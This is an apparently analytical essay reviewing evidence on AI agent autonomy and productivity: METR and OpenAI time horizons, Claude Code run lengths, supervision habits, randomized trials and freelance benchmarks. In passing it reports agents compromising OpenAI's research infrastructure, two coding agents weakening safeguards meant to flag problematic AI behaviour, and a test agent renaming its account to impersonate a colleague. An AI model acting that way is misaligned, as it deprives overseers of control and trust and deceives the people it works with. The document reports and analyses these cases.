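Saving time on some tasks may not speed up research by the same proportion. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably. Kwa's point about programming resembles Gwern's about slow human overseers. A commenter calculated that if other work is a strict bottleneck and originally took half of people's time, faster coding can at most double total code output.

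### Benchmark horizons and company records

Unaided success rates of 46% and 35% look low beside METR's 27-hour horizon. Naam argues that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Matching the models and requiring 80% success, he calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's, which he bases on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best models as of 1 September, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By those ratios, the internal 80% horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

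OpenAI's success rates support the 12-minute figure reasonably well. If the two bands are placed at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's S-shaped curve through October's 46% and 35% crosses 50% at about two and a quarter hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. This check is rough because two points determine the whole curve and the 80% figure lies far outside the range they cover.

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's charts of slow growth use the 80% level. Naam may well be right that agents have become only a little more reliable on short tasks, but OpenAI's agents got much better at finishing long ones, unless the apparent improvement comes from the change in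 what researchers delegate.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is weaker. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, into time horizons, and was not measured by METR. METR did measure a horizon of 27 hours, but at 50% success rather than 80%. Since 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, METR's result implies an 80% horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap but far smaller than 133 times. At 50% success, the gap is about twelve times.

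In an addendum, Naam considers the objections that ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacks, may be far ahead of the other companies. He also considers the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for a repair or a result that nobody could deliver, whereas a benchmark's designers can check beforehand that its tasks have solutions. Impossible tasks lower the measured horizon most when the required success rate is high. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Correcting OpenAI's October figures for that share would raise the 80% horizon from about 16 minutes to about 33. Closing the gap would take a much larger share of impossible tasks.

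Task selection complicates the comparison in other ways. A researcher may delegate a long shot because doing so takes only two minutes, which lowers the success rate, or may keep work that an agent would probably get wrong, which raises it. Researchers may also intervene because they are in a hurry or have changed their minds. OpenAI's unaided rate leaves out these tasks, even if the agent would eventually have finished them, whereas nobody interrupts METR's agents.

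Familiarity with the work may matter even more. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, which can be up to 18 times longer than they take the people who maintain the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows its systems, that alone could explain the twelvefold gap at 50% success, and METR's horizon and OpenAI's success rates could both be accurate. But Naam's figures would still be the better guide for a company deciding how much of its experts' work it can give to agents without checking the results.

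### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic has released less data on how often its agents succeed, but it gave METR unusual access to its internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff there about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

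The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone could argue from public models alone that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump, but he thinks that argument fails when the internal models are included.

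METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The evaluators also say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. It said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two but thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

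A faster pace would show that AI is very useful to Anthropic, but not that the usefulness comes from autonomy. Another of Anthropic's measures gives a little evidence about autonomy. The Rundown AI reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The faster progress dates from October 2025, at least four months before Claude led even 1% of the work. If AI caused much of the early speed-up, it must have done so mostly by assisting people. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and a change in pace over a few months is hard to date precisely. The figures are consistent with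 assistance causing much of the early speed-up and delegation becoming more important since.

### What people still do

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its data on agents' work fit this account. OpenAI used a scheme developed by Epoch AI to sort the text that agents produced into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since an agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence. Still, the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

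People also decide how much freedom the agents get. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Feng and colleagues would call the engineer an approver. Claude could do the difficult work alone, but the engineer made the short final decision on whether the repair took effect.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. People at OpenAI now review what agents do and limit what they can change as part of their work.

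Researchers may not stay better than AI agents at coming up with ideas. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

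## How long Claude Code users let the agent run

Anthropic has measured how long its users let an agent work before a person steps in, which OpenAI's totals of agent hours do not show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of data. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface (API). A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message.

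Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish but sees API calls only in isolation, so its data on run time come from Claude Code alone. Anthropic divides each session into turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

### Short turns and a long tail

Most turns are short. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, an AI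 newsletter, interprets the chart as showing a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

A median counts every run equally, so it doesn't show how much of the total running time comes from long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives enough percentiles to estimate this. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, collected Claude Code data from its customers. The median run lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. In every thousand runs, the longest 50 took at least 657 minutes in total, while the shortest 500 took at most 500 minutes. Long runs are rare but account for much of the time agents spend working. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes Claude sessions as increasingly made up of long-running agentic tasks.

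### Trust, habits and default settings

The longest turns grew steadily, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. If ability alone determined how long people let Claude run, turn length should have jumped at each release and stayed level in between. Anthropic infers that other things mattered too. Regular users may have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious tasks, and the product was improving.

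This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A better model can shorten turns by finishing the same work faster, but it can also lengthen them by encouraging people to try harder tasks. The two effects could cancel out and leave a smooth curve even if ability mattered a lot. Jellyfish did see the 99.9th percentile jump above 150 minutes when customers first tried Claude Opus 4.7, but by late April it had settled near 90, within the range of 70 to 100 minutes recorded for Opus 4.6. The jump may therefore have come mostly from experimentation.

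The effect of product design on run length is easier to see. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Some of that difference may come from people choosing auto mode for longer jobs. But removing permission prompts lengthens runs even if the model is no better, and the work is unlikely to have become nine times as valuable.

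Anthropic concludes from the February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It contrasts the 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The steady rise is better evidence, because if users got good results from longer runs without a new model, the same model could presumably have run that long earlier. However, Anthropic did not show that the longest turns produced good results, so models that ran longer might not do more useful work.

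### How experienced users supervise

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve every action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Users have little reason to interrupt while they are approving each step, but once they let the agent run, they have to stop it when it goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, these users are moving from approver towards observer, though they step in more than a pure observer would. They may also be attempting harder tasks, and people who dislike working this way probably give up long before their 750th session.

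Users can approve an action without checking it. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's August figures, says that users approved 97% of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they were evidently much more willing to challenge the agent's plans than its individual steps.

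Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) help explain this. One person admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing. Another put some directories and commands off limits in advance. A third thought that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose, because the user became "more of a maintainer of AI". Approval rates therefore reflect time pressure as well as trust, and some supervision happens before the agent starts.

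Claude also stops on its own to ask for input. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 7% came from users who had already received enough help to continue by themselves, so the run was useful to them even though it was unfinished.

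Customers also appear to supervise the agents they build on the API fairly closely. Claude classified the sampled tool calls and found some sign of a human in the loop in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, possibly because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats these estimates as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

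### Whether more freedom improved the results

Anthropic's most suggestive result comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic presents this as users granting more autonomy and getting better outcomes.

Better models would explain both changes. An agent that makes fewer mistakes succeeds more often and needs less correction, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during those months. Staff also had more practice by December. Fewer interventions alone probably could not have doubled the success rate, unless people had been interrupting runs that were going well. The success rate also covers only the most difficult category of task, while the intervention count is an average over sessions in general, so the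 drop in interventions could have come mostly from easier tasks.

Claude was already useful to these employees when it worked briefly and they checked its work. In an earlier survey with 2025 data, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors and understand existing code, and they estimated that it made them 50% more productive. The figure is self-reported, but they gave it when Claude needed a lot of intervention.

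*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data that follow individual employees, and found that the same person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the comparison covered 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not, and that agent-written code was deleted or reverted no more often than human-written code. Following the same person removes fixed differences in skill, but engineers chose when to adopt, and one might do so at the start of a project that needs a lot of new code. The study also compares having an agent with not having one, so it does not isolate the effect of giving an agent more freedom.

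The study does give a reason to expect that freedom makes agents more useful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. By the formula Gwern uses, an infinitely fast model would shorten such a session by only a fifth, while eliminating the waits would make it five times faster. The employee would not become five times more productive, though, because five agents that each wait 80% of the time still keep one working on average, and the person directing them may never be idle. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

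People's attention is scarce. Hochstein notes that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This scarcity makes an agent that needs less attention worth more, as long as the work nobody reads is good. This supports the added-value claim.

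### What experts delegate

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average.

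Users who knew more about the task got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These comparisons are between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month.

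Experts write more precise instructions and notice errors sooner, which could explain both the longer chains of actions and the better results, so the pattern doesn't show that longer chains cause success. The expertise ratings may also be partly circular, because the classifier rated expertise from the same transcript, including whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. If the pattern is real, it suggests that giving an agent more to do works best when the person directing it knows the subject.

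The study also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October and April, and it rose by about a third or more for sessions spent building, operating or fixing software. The median turn length barely changed through mid-February, so the typical session may have become more valuable without the agent typically running for longer. The estimates are coarse, and they are based on the task the user attempted, whether or not the agent completed it well.

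### Output from very long runs

Jellyfish compared the length of turns with the number of commits (saved changes to code) and merged pull requests (proposed changes that a team has accepted). Turns in the shortest 90% averaged 0.020 commits, while those in the longest 0.1% averaged 0.404, about 20 times as many. Merged pull requests rose about elevenfold, from 0.016 to 0.178 per turn. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive.

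The longest turns were more productive per turn than the short ones, but not per minute. A turn in the top group lasted at least 94 minutes, so it produced at most 0.0043 commits a minute. Even if every turn between the median and the 90th percentile had lasted eight minutes, the short turns would have averaged about four minutes each and produced nearly 0.005 commits a minute.

Output per turn might still be the better measure if human attention is what limits the work. But dividing a job into more turns automatically lowers that figure. If a programmer makes a change over twenty short turns and commits it at the end, the average is 0.05 commits per turn. If an agent makes the same change in one long run, the average is 1.

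Jellyfish's measure of supervision has a similar problem. It is the share of a turn's time in which a person is active, so two minutes of attention is half of a four-minute turn but only 2% of a 100-minute turn. This must explain some of the rise in lightly supervised turns, from 9% of the shortest group to 83% of the longest. Among long turns, lightly supervised ones added about 11,800 net lines of code on average and closely supervised ones about 1,000, though more code also takes longer to review. Jellyfish does not know whether people stepped in because the agent was going wrong or because the tasks needed less code.

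Some of the longest runs involved hardly any work. In a small sample, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that ran a check every ten minutes without producing anything.

### Long runs with few consequential actions

An agent can also run for a long time while changing very little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Requiring a person's approval for those two actions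 could have prevented the damage without anyone watching the other 96.

This is only one example, but it shows why run time is a poor measure of usefulness or risk. The run was long because it had failed. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Autonomy and risk also did not always rise together in Anthropic's API data, where Claude scored groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 on each. Routine checks on whether systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

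The drawback of approving only the consequential actions is that the error may have happened much earlier. Wang and colleagues had Claude trace the faults in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a 45-minute run, that would mean a mistake after eight minutes that didn't show in the output for another half an hour. In 72% of the failures, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of the faults (71 of 95) began in the agents' goals, plans, evidence or memory. Claude Code users who reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests may therefore be focusing roughly where errors tend to begin.

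## Experiments on what AI assistance is worth to workers

Claude Code's users decide when to use the agent and how far to trust it, so records of their use mix the tool's effect with people's reasons for using it. Researchers can separate the two by randomly choosing who gets AI or which tasks people may use it on. Some have done this with office workers and programmers. Two other large studies followed programmers before and after they started using AI tools.

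### Thirteen chatbots and a control group

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks from their own professions. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some participants worked without AI, and the others each had one of 13 models, assigned at random. An acceptable submission earned $15, and the pay doubled if experienced professionals graded the work 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 7.

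Access to AI raised total earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, an increase of 146%. About half of the gain came from faster work and half from better grades. These figures come from a regression that adjusts for profession and task. Without that adjustment, average earnings rose from $1.34 to $2.30 a minute, or 71%.

The average time saved was only about two minutes and was not statistically significant. Earnings per minute can still rise sharply if a few people finish very quickly. Two people who each spend 25 minutes on a $15 task earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes five minutes and the other 45, their total time is the same, but their earnings per minute average $1.67. The gain in speed therefore probably comes from a minority of very fast workers, who presumably left most of the task to the model.

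AI added $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, such as interpreting statistical results or writing a report. On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, such as building a project timeline in spreadsheet software and emailing it, AI added only $0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants had ordinary chat interfaces with few tools, so they had to do much of this work by hand. The result therefore doesn't show how well an agent with access to the spreadsheet would have done. It does suggest that advice alone is worth much less when most of the job is carrying it out, which mildly supports the added-value claim.

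### Better models, but no better assisted work

Merali also had graders score the answers the models gave to the analytical tasks without human help. The average grade rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The best models averaged above 6, while people working alone averaged 3.5.

People with AI averaged a grade of about 4.35, whichever model they had. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute on their grades is roughly −0.33 to 0.27, so assisted work almost certainly improved less with better models than the models' unaided answers did. People improved the drafts of a weak model whose own answers earned about 3.5, but made the drafts of one of the strongest models worse.

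This comparison comes close to a proper test of the added-value claim, because the same models did the same tasks with and without a person. The strongest models produced better work without the person, which also saved the person's time. Advanced chess reached a similar point once human mistakes began to decide games.

Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard of quality. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they settled for an average below the bonus threshold.

 

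The participants may not have recognised how good the model's answer was, or they may have prompted the model less well than the researchers did. The tasks were also self-contained, whereas in an ordinary job people often know things about the client or the project that the model hasn't been given.

The models needed very little autonomy to get these grades, because each only had to write an answer. A participant could have read the answer and submitted it unchanged, and a person would still have made the final decision. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the results favour making the person an approver rather than a collaborator. They are evidence against having people rewrite good work, but they don't support letting an AI act without permission.

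### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial in software found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks averaging two hours. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed their tasks first, and the researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which to allow AI.

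The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. They expected it to save 24% of their time and believed afterwards that it had saved 20%. They were free to ignore AI whenever it seemed unhelpful, so they evidently could not tell when it was slowing them down. This is a good reason to distrust surveys like the one at OpenAI.

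In August 2025, METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

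One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect. Developers probably leave out the tasks on which an agent would do most of the work, so the trial underestimates the value of delegation more than the value of assistance.

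Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined the Claude Code work of seven METR staff and estimated that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times faster on it. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. A trial that has people do one task at a time would miss gains from running agents in parallel. METR treats the estimates as a soft upper bound, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. It is now considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning AI access by developer instead of by task.

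Speed can also differ from value. METR (2026) distinguishes how much faster people could do their old tasks from how much longer their new tasks would take without AI. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. For example, a programmer without AI might fix four bugs in an eight-hour day. AI cuts the time per bug from two hours to 90 minutes, and the time to build a dashboard from eight hours to 30 minutes, so the programmer now fixes five bugs and builds a dashboard in a day. The old work is 1.33 times faster, but the new work would take 18 hours without AI, which is 2.25 times as long. If the dashboard is barely useful, the gain in value is close to the lower figure. The 349 technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value.

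### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

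AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may simply use AI more. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, and the latter was not statistically significant. This fits the poor results in METR's first trial, which used large, mature projects.

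The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though reversals are a crude measure of quality and would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose to 84%. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company therefore gave its AI tools more latitude as output grew, and it might not have reached the target if people had still reviewed nearly everything. This is some evidence for the added-value claim, but He and colleagues could not estimate how much the lighter review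 contributed, because it began for all the developers at about the same time.

### From writing code to releasing software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting software projects. They compared people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and separated three types of tool. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as a programmer types. The second is an agent that edits and runs code while the programmer supervises. The third works alone on an assigned task and returns a pull request. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as percentages of developers' earlier output.

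| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | not reported |

Adding up the estimated increases in commits gives the study's headline figure of about 180%, and doing the same for releases gives 30%. These totals combine estimates from different groups of developers, so they do not describe any one group's experience. The 30% also includes no effect from agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves and any time they free for the programmer to do so would count towards the effect of supervised agents.

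In the table, supervised agents raised releases twice as much as autocomplete did. But developers adopted autocomplete in 2022 and supervised agents in 2025, so some of the difference may come from three years of progress in the models rather than from greater autonomy. Comparing supervised agents with agents working alone is fairer because both come from 2025. The agents working alone added fewer commits but slightly more pull requests, which suggests that developers were still getting much of their benefit under supervision.

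Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further work. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the further work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace the further work. The best fit to the autocomplete data is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With these values, the next stage can grow by a factor of at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, even if *A* is infinite.

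There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, so by this model unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so they must also have helped at later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is highly simplified, but it gives a reason to expect more value from AI as it takes over more of the stages that people still handle. It also fits Gwern's argument that the slowest human step limits the whole process.

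More releases may not mean more value to users either. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents became common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### What these designs can isolate

All four of these studies mainly compare having AI with not having it, and none randomly assigned different amounts of autonomy. METR randomised permission to use AI, and Merali randomised which model people had. The two adoption studies depend on the assumption that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as the comparison group's.

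AI assistance can have value even when the AI has little autonomy. Merali's participants did better analytical work with a chatbot that could do little except reply. Autocomplete is even less autonomous, since programmers accept or reject each suggestion, but it still raised releases by about 10%. These gains count against a strict version of the necessity claim, though its defenders could reply that 10% is not "very useful".

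The trials cannot show what share of AI's possible value comes from assistance. Suppose assistance makes a worker 50% more productive. That is most of the available gain if the same model working alone would have brought a gain of 60%, but only a tenth if it would have brought 500%. A trial that compares assisted workers only with unassisted ones would give the same result in both cases.

In Merali's grades, people alone averaged 3.5, people with AI 4.35, and the strongest models alone about 6. As a rough estimate for this one kind of work, people with those models got about a third of the possible improvement in quality. The tasks took less than half an hour, though, and came with everything the model needed. For longer work, the share people get also depends on how often an AI can finish a whole job by itself and how much harm its mistakes do.

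## Paid freelance and office jobs done by AI from start to finish

Merali's short tasks show little about how well AI can do a whole job. Several benchmarks now use longer pieces of work and put a price on each one. People who infer economic value from time horizons assume that longer jobs pay more and that AI is less likely to complete them. These benchmarks make it possible to test both assumptions.

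### Price and success in software jobs

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) consists of over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that paid a total of $1 million. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) notes that leading models could not do most of them at the time. OpenAI also observed that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate.

If the more expensive jobs generally took longer, and longer jobs were generally harder for models, models should have failed more often at the expensive ones. They did not, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong for these jobs. The first seems more likely to be wrong, since METR found that length predicts failure on its own software tasks, and a client may pay extra because a repair is urgent.

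Either way, the finding weakens the inference that a longer task horizon makes a model more valuable. A model that completed 30% of jobs at every price would earn about 30% of the money on offer, including about 30% of the money for the most expensive jobs. A later model that completed 60% would earn twice as much. Earnings would then depend on the overall success rate, and a longer horizon would increase them only by raising that rate.

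### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. It contains 240 complete projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the input files and may not ask questions. Evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

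In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work for six of the projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from July 2026: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, because evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

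Some of the improvement comes from giving the agents larger computing budgets and having a second agent criticise their work before they submitted it. The original limit was $30 of computing per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, while the newer agents could spend $50, or $150 in Fable 5's case. However, the July scores predate stronger models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

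The Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and concluded that time horizons do not suit this range of work. Models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. But Fable 5 passed on only about 38 projects and GPT-5.5 on 15, so a moderate decline in success with length would be hard to detect.

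The 2025 data also give little sign that agents succeeded only on cheap projects. Manus's six successes had cost $1,720 in total, an average of $287. That is above the median price, though less than half the mean of $633, because a few projects costing up to $10,000 or more pull the mean up.

### Professional deliverables

Results from the same period looked far better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared AI and human deliverables without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, they rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as the human's or better. That score is over a year old, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

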